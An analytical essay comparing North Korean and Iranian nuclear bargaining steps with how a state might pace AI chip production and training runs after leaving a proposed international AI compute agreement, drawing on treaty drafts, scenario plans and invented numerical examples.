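North Korea and Iran occasionally got what they asked for after a limited breach, but more often they got only talks or nothing. In more than half the cases, a formal rebuke or penalty followed. Going slowly did not reliably protect them from attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran, which had held back for years, while nobody attacked North Korea in 2003, when it worked about as fast as its equipment allowed.

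### What each step brought

The table covers 15 episodes in which one of the two governments broke a limit, slowed down or made an offer, and wanted something identifiable in return. It leaves out steps without a clear demand, such as North Korea's restart of its old reactor in 2013. The last two columns record what happened afterwards, whether or not the step caused it.

| Step | Demand | Obtained | Lost |
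|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea gives notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 | No inspection of two waste sites; talks with Washington | Talks and an American security assurance | Security Council asks it to reconsider |
| Unloads the reactor, 1994 | A deal with Washington | 500,000 tonnes of oil a year; promise of two reactors | IAEA technical aid; eight years of plutonium production |
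| Stops canning fuel, 1998 | American compliance with the 1994 deal | Renewed American diplomacy | Nothing identifiable |
| Expels inspectors, leaves the treaty and restarts plants, 2002–03 | Security assurances and aid | Talks in Beijing, no aid | IAEA referral to the Security Council; the reactor project |
| Slows the unloading, 2008 | Faster oil deliveries | Some oil, still late | Nothing identifiable |
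| Stops disabling the plants, August–October 2008 | Removal from the American terrorism list | Removal from the list | An oral promise to allow limited checks |
| Expels inspectors and reprocesses fuel, 2009 | An apology from the Security Council | Nothing | Undelivered energy aid |
| Iran takes five steps, 2019–20 | European help with oil and banking | One small deal through the INSTEX payment channel | Formal European complaint |
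| Enriches to 20, then 60 per cent and curbs inspections, 2021 | An end to American sanctions | Talks in Vienna, no relief | No formal penalty |
| Removes cameras and enriches to 60 per cent at Fordow, 2022 | No more IAEA censures | Nothing | A second censure |
| Slows output of 60 per cent uranium, mid-2023 | Sanctions relief | A pause in American sanctions on oil exports | Some uranium |
| Threatens to expand, then speeds up again, late 2023 | No IAEA censure | No censure until June 2024 | Censure in June 2024 |
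| Offers to cap its 60 per cent stock, November 2024 | No IAEA censure | Nothing | Censure the same month |
| Feeds Fordow with richer uranium, December 2024 | Sanctions relief | Five rounds of talks in 2025 | Finding of non-compliance, then attack |
| Keeps inspectors out of bombed sites, from July 2025 | An end to the attacks, and a wider deal | Nothing | Return of UN sanctions; referral to the Security Council |

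In four of the 15 episodes, the state got something substantial it had asked for: North Korea in 1993, in 1994 and in October 2008, and Iran in 2023. In a fifth, Iran put off a censure for several months in the winter of 2023–24. Four others led to talks without a concession, and six led to little or nothing. Sanctions, a censure or a similar penalty followed nine of the 15. These totals depend on how we group steps into episodes. If we counted Iran's five steps of 2019–20 separately, the number of episodes that led to little or nothing would rise from six to ten.

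The largest concession followed the fastest and least reversible step. North Korea emptied its reactor in weeks in 1994, destroying evidence that nobody could recover, and within months it had the promise of oil and two reactors. In 2007, less than a year after its first nuclear test, other governments promised it a million tonnes of fuel oil. Neither event shows that moving quickly wins concessions, because North Korea had to stop its plants in return both times. But these promises would be hard to explain if other governments made concessions because a country moved slowly.

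### Sequence and cause

The strongest evidence that moving slowly won concessions comes from October 2008, when North Korea resumed disabling its plants within days of the United States removing it from the terrorism list. However, the United States had agreed to do this a year earlier, and getting it to keep a promise is easier than winning a new concession. North Korea was in a similar position in 1998, when it complained that the United States was not keeping to the 1994 deal.

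Winning concessions also depended on whether the other side could grant them. The American government could give a security assurance or take a country off a list on its own. In 2019 Iran asked the Europeans to make up for American sanctions, which meant persuading private banks and oil companies to risk their business in the United States. The Europeans might have failed however quickly or slowly Iran moved.

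There is some direct evidence of why Washington declined to censure Iran at the IAEA board in November 2023 and March 2024. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer 2026), Eric Brewer, a former counterproliferation director at the US National Security Council, reports that Western diplomats told him Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme and escalating in the region. They said it also discouraged its European partners from censuring Iran for the same reason. American officials told Brewer that a censure would not have reversed the programme. France, Germany and the United Kingdom never shared this caution, and by June 2024 they were ready to censure Iran without Washington, so Washington joined them.

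Iran's behaviour that winter suggests it was not trading restraint for leniency. It sped up its production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent immediately after the November meeting ended without a censure, which a government making that trade would have had little reason to do.

Many of the penalties were for something other than the pace of enrichment. The IAEA board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Iran could have enriched more slowly and still faced the finding. Some penalties followed Iran's steps, but Iran took several of its steps in 2022 and 2024 after censures. In 2009 the Security Council tightened sanctions on North Korea because of its second nuclear test, so the table does not count those sanctions as a penalty for reprocessing.

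We also don't know what either state would have gained by not taking these steps. Iran kept complying for a year after the American withdrawal and got little more than the promise of a payment channel. Compared with that, Iran may have lost almost nothing by taking the steps of 2019, although it didn't gain much from them.

### Why nobody bombed Yongbyon

In 1994 the United States came close to war over North Korea's reactor. Defense Secretary William Perry had his staff prepare a plan to destroy the Yongbyon plants with precision weapons. He and Ashton Carter, then one of his assistant secretaries, wrote in 2002 that they had been confident of destroying the reactor without spreading radioactivity, but much less confident about what would come next. Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and a strike on Yongbyon would probably have led to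 a general war.

American commanders expected to win such a war, but they estimated 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days, according to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*. Perry preferred to seek United Nations sanctions first and to reinforce the American troops in South Korea, though North Korea had said that it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On 16 June President Clinton and his advisers were discussing the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. He reported that Kim Il Sung was willing to freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay.

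North Korea's halt contributed to what followed by removing the immediate reason for a strike. The pace of its earlier work did not help, because unloading the reactor quickly had set off the crisis. Diplomats had time to work because spent fuel has to cool for some months before it can be reprocessed. Clinton might also have been less patient without the threat of North Korea's artillery.

In 2003 North Korea extracted plutonium from its spent fuel rods, as American officials had feared it would in 1994, and the United States did not attack. North Korea's artillery was still in place. American forces were preparing for the invasion of Iraq, which began in March, although the United States also moved 24 bombers to Guam that month, so it could still strike. South Korea's new president, Roh Moo-hyun, opposed an attack, and China arranged talks in Beijing in April. A raid would also have achieved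 less as the months passed. Once workers had moved the rods out of the storage pool and extracted the plutonium, they could hide it anywhere, and outsiders did not know where North Korea was working on enrichment.

The 2003 episode fits poorly with the theory that moving slowly makes a state safer, because North Korea did not move slowly and still was not attacked. Its artillery and the war in Iraq are better explanations. The artillery probably also helps explain why it was not attacked in 1994.

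### Iran: sabotage, then bombing

Iran's enemies attacked its programme covertly long before they bombed it openly. In July 2020, when Iran was still enriching to no more than about 4.5 per cent, an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz. Fakhrizadeh was killed that November, and an explosion hit the main enrichment plant the following April. Low enrichment did not spare Iran from sabotage, although sabotage may have appealed to Israel partly because the danger did not yet seem to justify open war.

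For six years after Iran's first step in May 2019, no state openly bombed its enrichment plants. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American bombers targeted the plant inside the mountain at Fordow. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at surface buildings at Isfahan, according to *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

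The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a report to its board dated 4 June 2026, lists seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material and were affected by the attacks, including all three enrichment plants that had been operating. In *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, Albright and Faragasso concluded from satellite images that the attacks had set the programme back significantly, but they did not account for the enriched uranium.

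The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. At the end of August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 2015 deal's 30-day procedure for restoring UN sanctions. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran and the United States did not agree on how to restore the deal within the 30 days, and the sanctions returned later that month. On 20 November the IAEA board asked for a full accounting of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

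### Were nuclear sites hit again in 2026?

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, on a much wider scale. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists the targets as Iran's leadership, military bases, missile factories and what was left of the nuclear programme. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the two sides signed a memorandum mediated by Pakistan. The United States then resumed its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on the Strait of Hormuz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026).

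News reports disagree about whether the nuclear sites were among the targets, partly because the IAEA changed its account in the first days. On 2 March its director general, Rafael Grossi, said he had no indication of a hit on a nuclear installation. The agency withdrew this the next day because new satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz (TRT World, 2026). The June report to the board also lists damage to other, non-nuclear buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station. It records severe damage to the heavy-water production plant at Khondab, which the IAEA does not class as a nuclear facility. Iran also reported an attack on its uranium-ore processing plant at Ardakan, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026).

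The attackers hit nuclear sites again but added little to the damage at the enrichment plants. The Institute for Science and International Security reached the same view from satellite images, The Jerusalem Post reported, and found that the attackers had concentrated on sites connected with building a weapon. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) says that Fordow and Isfahan were also struck a second time. The IAEA's account of the 2026 damage mentions neither, and it is the better source because it identifies the damaged buildings and explains how the agency knows. However, it stops in early June, so it cannot rule out later strikes.

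On 27 October Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had not seen any activity to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) notes that his statement undercut President Trump's case for the second war, and that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had told Congress much the same earlier in the year. The lack of repairs may have been another deliberate pause, but Iran may equally have lacked the means to rebuild, or expected any repaired building to be bombed again. Grossi's evidence also comes from satellites, which cannot see inside tunnels. The IAEA does not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran announced the day before the first attack.

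The inspectors have been back to Bushehr but not to any of the bombed sites. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any resolution. In 2006 the same kind of referral led to a series of sanctions.

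Access to the sites is one of the few things Iran has left to trade. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. In a report of 13 November, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" by which its inspectors might return. Two days later a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged facilities until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He thought the inspectors probably wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Whether or not he was right, a government whose plants have been bombed has a reason to keep others unsure of the damage.

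### More capability, less security

Brewer, who now works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, examined what Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly had done for it in the regional war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel, mainly from October 2023 to January 2025. He used Iranian statements and actions, press reports, published American intelligence assessments, and his own conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He admits that it is hard to tell from these sources how Iran's leaders saw their position, and that they did not all see it alike.

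At the start of that period, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks. In Brewer's account, Iran hoped this ability would keep the IAEA board and the UN from penalising it, discourage the United States and Israel from retaliating against it for attacks by armed groups it supported, and deter Israel from striking important targets inside Iran.

Until about April 2024 Iran seemed to be succeeding. Groups it backed attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria 19 times in ten days before the United States responded in late October 2023, and the total passed 170 by early February. Iran escaped censure in November and March. Iranian officials boasted about the nuclear programme. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said in January 2024 that Iran had achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. Early that year Iran slightly reduced its stock of uranium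 enriched to 60 per cent, after the United States had launched strikes in response to the killing of three American soldiers and Western officials had privately warned Iran about the stock. Brewer does not think the reduction changed Iran's breakout time.

In April 2024 Israel bombed an Iranian consulate building in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Before Israel retaliated, the commander responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites said that Iran might rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked those sites. Israel then hit only the air defences of one nuclear site, so Iranian officials may well have thought that the threat had worked.

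Iran's position then weakened sharply. The IAEA board censured Iran in June. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran had relied on to deter an attack, and destroyed about two thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. A second Iranian missile attack on Israel in October did little damage. Later that month, Israeli aircraft destroyed all of Iran's best air-defence systems and much of its capacity to make missile fuel.

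Brewer's most telling evidence is that Iran largely stopped threatening to build a bomb in October, while it was waiting for Israel's reply, even though an attack on its nuclear sites must have looked more likely then than in April. Eslami even stressed how long it would take Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Meanwhile, according to American and Israeli intelligence, Iranian scientists were quietly doing computer modelling and metallurgical work that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to see the programme as a weakness they needed to protect, and that by the end of the period Iran was becoming less secure as its nuclear capability grew.

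This result counts against Matthew Fuhrmann's theory that the mere ability to build a weapon can deter attack if a state can make fissile material, has a great deal at stake and has not plainly decided to arm. Brewer thinks Iran met all three conditions, with some doubt about the last, but it was attacked anyway. One reason he gives is that Israel had good enough intelligence to be confident it could strike before Iran finished a bomb.

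The correlation is real, but it comes from one country during one war. Iran's nuclear capability grew in the same months that it lost its air defences and the protection of Hezbollah, and that Donald Trump won the American presidential election, so we can't tell how much of Iran's loss of security the uranium caused. Brewer mostly takes this into account. He attributes Israel's decision to spare the enrichment plants in October 2024 to pressure from the Biden administration, and he thinks Trump's willingness to approve the 2025 attack was crucial. His study is about deterrence, so it offers little evidence on whether a slower programme could have won sanctions relief.

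The 2026 war fits the correlation badly. In February 2026 Iran's enrichment plants were in ruins and it was apparently not rebuilding them. It had far less nuclear capability than in June 2025, yet it suffered a much larger attack. Brewer attributes the second war to Iran's weakness, the mass protests of early 2026 and fears that Iran was rebuilding its conventional forces. That is plausible, but it means that losing nuclear capability did not make Iran safe.

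### What went wrong for Iran?

One lesson people draw is that Iran went too far. It passed the point after which, in Volpe's theory, a promise to stop is no longer easy to believe, and the restrictions the United States wanted in return grew until no Iranian government could accept them. Brewer agrees, and he names the covert weapons research as a key factor in Israel's decision to attack. The dates partly support him, since Israel attacked after six months in which Iran made 60 per cent uranium as fast as it could, and not in 2019 or 2020, when Iran was holding back. If this lesson is right, Iran's restraint was useful while it lasted and its mistake was to give it up.

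However, Iran had not always gained much by slowing down. Its slowdown in 2023 won a pause in some sanctions, but its modest offer of a cap in November 2024 did not stop the censure. After the censure, its government had little reason to think that a smaller programme would bring a better deal.

Others blame events that had little to do with enrichment. After October 2023 Israel was willing to take risks it had avoided before, and by 2025 Iran could no longer threaten it with Hezbollah. Israel also feared that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles. American officials have given several reasons for the 2026 war. Trump said he had to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, though most experts thought it was years away from one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States had to act before an Israeli attack provoked retaliation against American forces, and that Iran was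 building up missiles and drones as a shield for its nuclear programme. According to a United Nations transcript, Iran's representative at the Security Council blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018, Europe's failure to keep its promises and the attacks themselves.

These causes explain the timing of the attacks better than anything Iran did with its centrifuges. The size of the programme and the uranium stock better explain why Israel and the United States chose enrichment plants as their main targets in 2025. It seems likely that the programme gave Israel a reason to attack, and that Iran's other losses and a new American president gave it the opportunity. Iran controlled only the programme, and slowing it down in 2025 might have reduced Israel's reason to attack without removing the opportunity.

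The lesson that most worries other governments is that Iran should have built nuclear weapons. North Korea built them and nobody has bombed it, whereas Iran stayed a few steps away and has now been through two wars. Some Iranians made this argument before the attacks. In October 2024, 39 of parliament's 290 members called for a change in the country's defence doctrine, by which they meant nuclear weapons.

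Comparing Iran with North Korea makes nuclear weapons look more protective than they were. North Korea did not test a weapon until 2006, and in 1994 it had at most one or two bombs' worth of plutonium, so in its most dangerous years its protection was mainly its artillery near Seoul. Iran had no such protection by late 2024. If it had tried to finish a weapon then, the Israeli intelligence services that found Haniyeh, the Hamas leader Israel killed in Tehran that July, would have had a fair chance of noticing. An earlier attempt, while Hezbollah was still strong, might have gone better, but we cannot know. Iran hurt its enemies more in 2026 by attacking Gulf energy plants and controlling the Strait of Hormuz than it ever had by enriching uranium.

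Iran may still be able to act on this lesson. In March 2026 the IAEA estimated that a little over 200 kilograms of Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium was still at Isfahan, with more at Natanz, but nobody outside Iran has checked it since the first attack. How much of the stock survived is unclear, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich it further, and the inspectors cannot say how many it has.

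## Can chip production be slowed, shown and reversed as enrichment can?

Iran could raise its enrichment level within hours, let inspectors measure the result and dilute the uranium later. These properties made enrichment usable for bargaining, whatever Iran's motives were. Chip production shares some of these properties. No AI compute agreement is in force, so the comparison rests on proposals, how the chip industry works and an invented example.

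### What an agreement would contain

One of the two fullest proposals is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn how to control it. The United States and China would lead the agreement and run its governing council, which could act only when both agreed.

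Under the draft, states would limit training, the computation that produces an AI model, by its number of arithmetic operations. They would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need inspectors' approval, and smaller runs would need none.

States would also have to account for their chips. Under the draft, any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would submit a register of these groups within 120 days and update it every 90 days. Inspectors on site would check what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch them off if the inspectors could not tell.

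Factories could keep working as long as inspectors could follow each new chip from fabrication to a declared facility. If inspectors could not track a factory's chips, production there would stop until they could. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year to keep a state from building up spare capacity that it could use after withdrawing. The cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. Scher and colleagues considered banning all new AI chips, but preferred to keep the benefits of using them for permitted work.

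The other proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters under Daniel Kokotajlo. They offer its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays AI of this kind from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's contributors, the two governments would restrict chip sales to licensed customers, put auditors in the factories, and move existing chips to data centres that both sides could inspect. The forecasters think this would cover at least 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

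Under Plan A, chip production would continue, computing power would keep growing, and the two governments would raise the permitted level of AI together. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a version that would heavily restrict the supply of chips. Kokotajlo's group relies instead on each side being able to disable or destroy the other's new chips if the deal fails. A summary of a July 2026 interview with him, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes two ways of doing this. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's new chips, or each could build its new data centres in a third country, where the other could destroy them without starting a world war.

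*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight other proposals, of which six would track chip production and only two would cap it. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete halt as a last resort, but a feasible one because so few plants can make these chips.

A state leaving the agreement would start from a different position in each case. After a halt, its plants would be idle, with nothing on the production lines. After a cap, they would be running below capacity, and the state could speed them up. If the agreement had only tracked chips, the plants would already be running at whatever speed the market supported. The state could break that agreement without making extra chips, by sending new ones to places that inspectors could not visit.

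### Chips held and chips added

Chip stock is the number of chips a state already holds, and chip flow is the number it adds each month. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state leaving an agreement holds 1,000,000 AI chips and its plants can make 100,000 a month. A chip takes three months to make from the day a blank silicon wafer enters the plant, so a state starting with empty production lines gets no new chips for the first three months.

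After twelve months, the state has received nine months of output, because the wafers it started in the last three months are still in the plant. At full speed, that is 900,000 chips, which brings its total to 1.9 million. At a fifth of full speed, it is 180,000, for a total of 1.18 million. If the state runs at a fifth of full speed for six months and then at full speed, it gets 120,000 chips from the slow period and 300,000 from wafers started in the next three months, for a total of 1.42 million.

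| Before leaving | After leaving | Chips at month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production halted | Full speed | 1.00 million | 1.30 million | 1.90 million |
| Production halted | 20 per cent | 1.00 million | 1.06 million | 1.18 million |
| Production halted | 20 per cent, then full speed from month 6 | 1.00 million | 1.06 million | 1.42 million |
| Capped at 20 per cent | Full speed | 1.06 million | 1.36 million | 1.96 million |
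| Tracked only, at full speed | Full speed | 1.30 million | 1.60 million | 2.20 million |

The state's chip stock is the same for the first three months whichever speed it chooses, and then the gap between the faster and slower options grows by 80,000 chips a month. Even at full speed, a state that starts from a halt needs 13 months to double its stock. In early 2019 Iran could have doubled its stock of enriched uranium in about two months. For at least the first year of a dispute over chips, most of the danger would come from chips the state already had, whereas in a dispute over enrichment most of it comes from material the state has yet to make.

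Koopmanschap and Barten quote a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it attributed 1.12 million to China. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still need to be found even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their share of the total.

The example leaves out wear, and Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually have a useful life of only a few years. If they last four years, a stock of a million loses about 21,000 chips a month, slightly more than the slow plant makes. Producing at the 20 per cent pace would then only keep the stock roughly level. That is close to what a cap meant to allow replacement would have permitted anyway, so other states could hardly treat it as an escalation.

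The three-month figure is also an assumption, and packaging and testing could make the process longer. If the whole process took five months, the state would have 1.7 million chips after a year at full speed and 1.14 million at the slow pace. With a longer process, the choice of speed takes longer to affect the number of finished chips, and other states have more time to respond.

### Can a state choose its output?

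A chip plant can make fewer AI chips by starting fewer wafers, so a state could order it to run at a fifth of capacity. The order would be expensive because the owners would still have to pay for the building and machines, and the state would lose the chips the plant did not make. At $31,000 each, roughly the 2025 price of an H100, the 80,000 chips a month in the example would be worth about $2.5 billion.

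Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has very few civilian uses, so Iran lost almost no income by making less of it. AI chips bring in revenue every day from ordinary uses such as chatbots and writing software. They have also stayed scarce. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years before, although newer chips were more efficient. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in June 2026 that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 per cent of its value. That estimate covers delayed computing power, so it is only an indirect guide to the cost of slowing a chip factory.

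A plant that makes fewer AI chips does not have to stand idle, because some of the same production processes also make smartphone chips. That capacity is in demand. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes an American rule under which companies that want to sell AI chips to China must certify that the sales will not use up factory capacity needed for American customers. If a state can switch its plant to other products, going slowly costs it less than the $2.5 billion suggests. But it can't quickly turn a half-finished smartphone chip into an AI chip, so every switch back to AI chips restarts the three-month wait.

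Because chips are commercially valuable, a state that held back production during a slow restart would give up income, which is better evidence of restraint than Iran gave by holding back 60 per cent uranium. Making more chips would be a weak threat, because a state would have good reason to make them even if it had no demands and no interest in dangerous AI.

Not every state controls the plants it would want to slow down or speed up. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 per cent. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States left an agreement, it could not simply order TSMC to change its output in Taiwan.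 China has a growing supply chain of its own, so it would control a larger share of its production, but that production would be smaller.

A state can make AI chips only as fast as the most limited stage of production allows. Suppose the state in the example can make 100,000 processors a month, but foreign suppliers cut it off, leaving enough memory for only 30,000 complete chips a month. An output of 20,000 a month would then be two thirds of what the state could make, though someone who counted only the processor plants would put it at a fifth.

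### Can others see how fast it is going?

Outsiders know where the important plants are. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret plant for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. Hiding a chip factory would therefore be much harder for a state than hiding Fordow was for Iran.

It is harder to see how many AI chips a plant makes than to see the plant itself. A factory that makes several kinds of chip can look the same from outside whether AI chips are a tenth of its output or all of it. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell what a chip can do from its appearance, though today's AI chips stand out for their large memory and specialised circuits. They propose that inspectors watch memory production, processor fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly. If a departing state sent the inspectors away, other governments could still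 estimate its output from how much memory and equipment it bought abroad, but this would work badly if the state made its own.

Suppose inspectors leave for a year, and when they return the state shows them 180,000 new chips and says it ran at a fifth of full speed while they were gone. It could have made up to 900,000, so the inspectors have to establish that it didn't make the other 720,000. The IAEA had the same difficulty with Iran's centrifuges after 2021.

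Chips are also easier to hide than the factories that made them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. A state could split the missing 720,000 chips among 72 sites of that size. That would still be a big operation, and construction workers or electricity companies might reveal it. But a state that wanted others to believe in its restraint would do better to leave the inspectors in its factories.

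### Does a step take effect quickly?

In the example, an order to make more chips does not increase a state's computing power for at least three months. The state then has to install and power the chips. New data centres often wait a long time for permits and grid connections, though a state in a hurry could put the chips into existing buildings or override its own planning rules.

The delay between starting wafers and finishing chips gives other states more time to respond, provided they can see how many wafers the plant is starting. But it also makes the step less effective at putting pressure on them. Iran's change of feed at Fordow in December 2024 raised its output within weeks. A chip producer that raised its wafer starts from 20 to 100 per cent of capacity would get no extra chips for three months, and by then the negotiations might have moved on.

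Chip production is slow to stop as well. A state running at a fifth of capacity still has 60,000 unfinished chips in the plant when it stops feeding in new wafers, and at full capacity it has 300,000. It can let the plant finish them, under inspection if it wants to reassure others, or scrap them. A state can stop centrifuges much faster, and they hold far less unfinished material.

Chip counts also lack the recognised thresholds that enrichment levels have. Everyone involved in the Iranian dispute understood that enriching to 20 per cent was a serious step and 60 per cent a more serious one. The difference between 1.06 million and 1.1 million chips has no such meaning. Negotiators could create a threshold by writing a cap into the agreement, and a state could then announce that it had passed the cap, as Iran did with its 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium.

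### Can it be undone?

Chips are easy to put back under control if inspectors know they exist. Under either proposal, the state could move its extra chips into monitored data centres and go on earning money from them. It could also switch them off and let inspectors seal them, though they would lose value while idle. The harshest option is to destroy them, which would be expensive. In the example, the slow producer's 180,000 new chips would be worth about $5.6 billion at the H100's price, whereas Iran could have diluted its enriched uranium cheaply.

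Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors oversee and certify the destruction of chips, and that a broken chip count as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. This rule would stop a state from reporting chips as scrap and then using them elsewhere.

A state would keep whatever its engineers learned. If it improved its manufacturing while outside the agreement, it could return to its old output and still be able to make chips faster next time. Any new machines it had installed would also remain unless the parties agreed to remove them. Scher and colleagues worry about machines for this reason, and about a state that builds a chip industry while it is a member and then leaves. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but both the United States and China would have to approve each sale of chip-making equipment.

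Plan A would make part of a departure impossible to reverse, because the other side would destroy the chips made since the deal. Suppose the state in the example had 1 million chips when the deal began and made another 1.2 million under it. If the switches worked, leaving would cut its stock from 2.2 million to 1 million, and its plants would have to replace the rest. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that data centres designed to be easy to destroy would tempt one side to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them during a false alarm. Each government would also be under pressure to use its own centres before losing them.

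The draft treaty also allows for switches, but gives control of them to the council. Council decisions need the agreement of both the United States and China, so on a plain reading either could block a decision to disable its own chips. The switches would therefore be useful mainly against smaller members. Under Plan A, by contrast, each of the two powers could disable the other's new chips without its consent.

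### Why training would be the faster signal

A state that wanted to pressure others soon after leaving would get quicker results from the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in their draft. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours, and could complete a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. Real runs would take longer because large groups of chips lose some time sending data to one another. Even so, a tenth of the stock in the example could finish such a run long before the factory delivered its first new chip. The state would also need engineers, data and software, which it would probably have if it had built advanced AI before the agreement.

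Training also has recognisable steps, which chip counts lack. A state could announce a run at twice the limit, and later one at ten times the limit, much as Iran raised its enrichment level from 4.5 to 20 to 60 per cent. It can stop a run at any moment and cancel the next one without scrapping anything. It can also go slowly by using fewer chips.

Others would notice such a run almost immediately if their inspectors were still in the data centres, because the inspectors would have to approve any run of that size and would see the state begin without their approval. Without inspectors it would be much harder to tell. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would probably be difficult to work out what chips were doing from outside signs such as power consumption if a well-resourced state was trying to hide it. A busy data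 centre might only be answering customers' questions with an old model. The state could prove it had trained a new model by letting others test it, but that would reveal what the model could do.

A large training run is hard to undo, though, as was Iran's work on uranium metal. A finished model is a file of numbers that someone can copy, and no inspector can be sure that a state has deleted every copy. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what anyone trains.

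A state could reduce this problem by choosing a run that breaks the limit but is no larger than runs that companies had finished before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, so one more of the same size would add little. This would become less true over the years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years despite the draft's restrictions on research, a run of the same size could match what once took 27 times as much computation, and others could no longer assume that it was harmless.

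## Would a state leaving an AI compute agreement pace its chip production or rush it?

A great power leaving such an agreement would probably run its chip plants as fast as it could, unless its main rival stayed within the limits. A weaker state would probably go more slowly, though often because it lacked machines or suppliers. These are inferences from each state's likely motives, how great powers have left other agreements, and a few proposals and models. According to Friedman, even the forecasters behind Plan A, who support a deal, see a roughly 48 per cent chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

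### Reasons to go slowly

A government may leave because it dislikes the terms and still want an agreement. Friedman expects the hardest disputes to be about relative power, such as who keeps the technological lead and who sets the limits. He thinks terms generous enough to attract either China or the United States would be hard for the other to accept. A government that wanted a larger share of the permitted chips could restart a fifth of its idle capacity, name the share it wanted and offer to stop again. If it ran every plant at full capacity, the other members would probably restart theirs too, leaving no agreement to improve.

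A state might also go slowly to protect its plants. Chip factories have delicate machines that take years to replace, and rivals have less reason to attack a factory that makes few AI chips. This reason is weaker than it was for Iran, because even if the state restarted at full speed, new chips would arrive slowly enough to leave rivals time for sanctions and talks.

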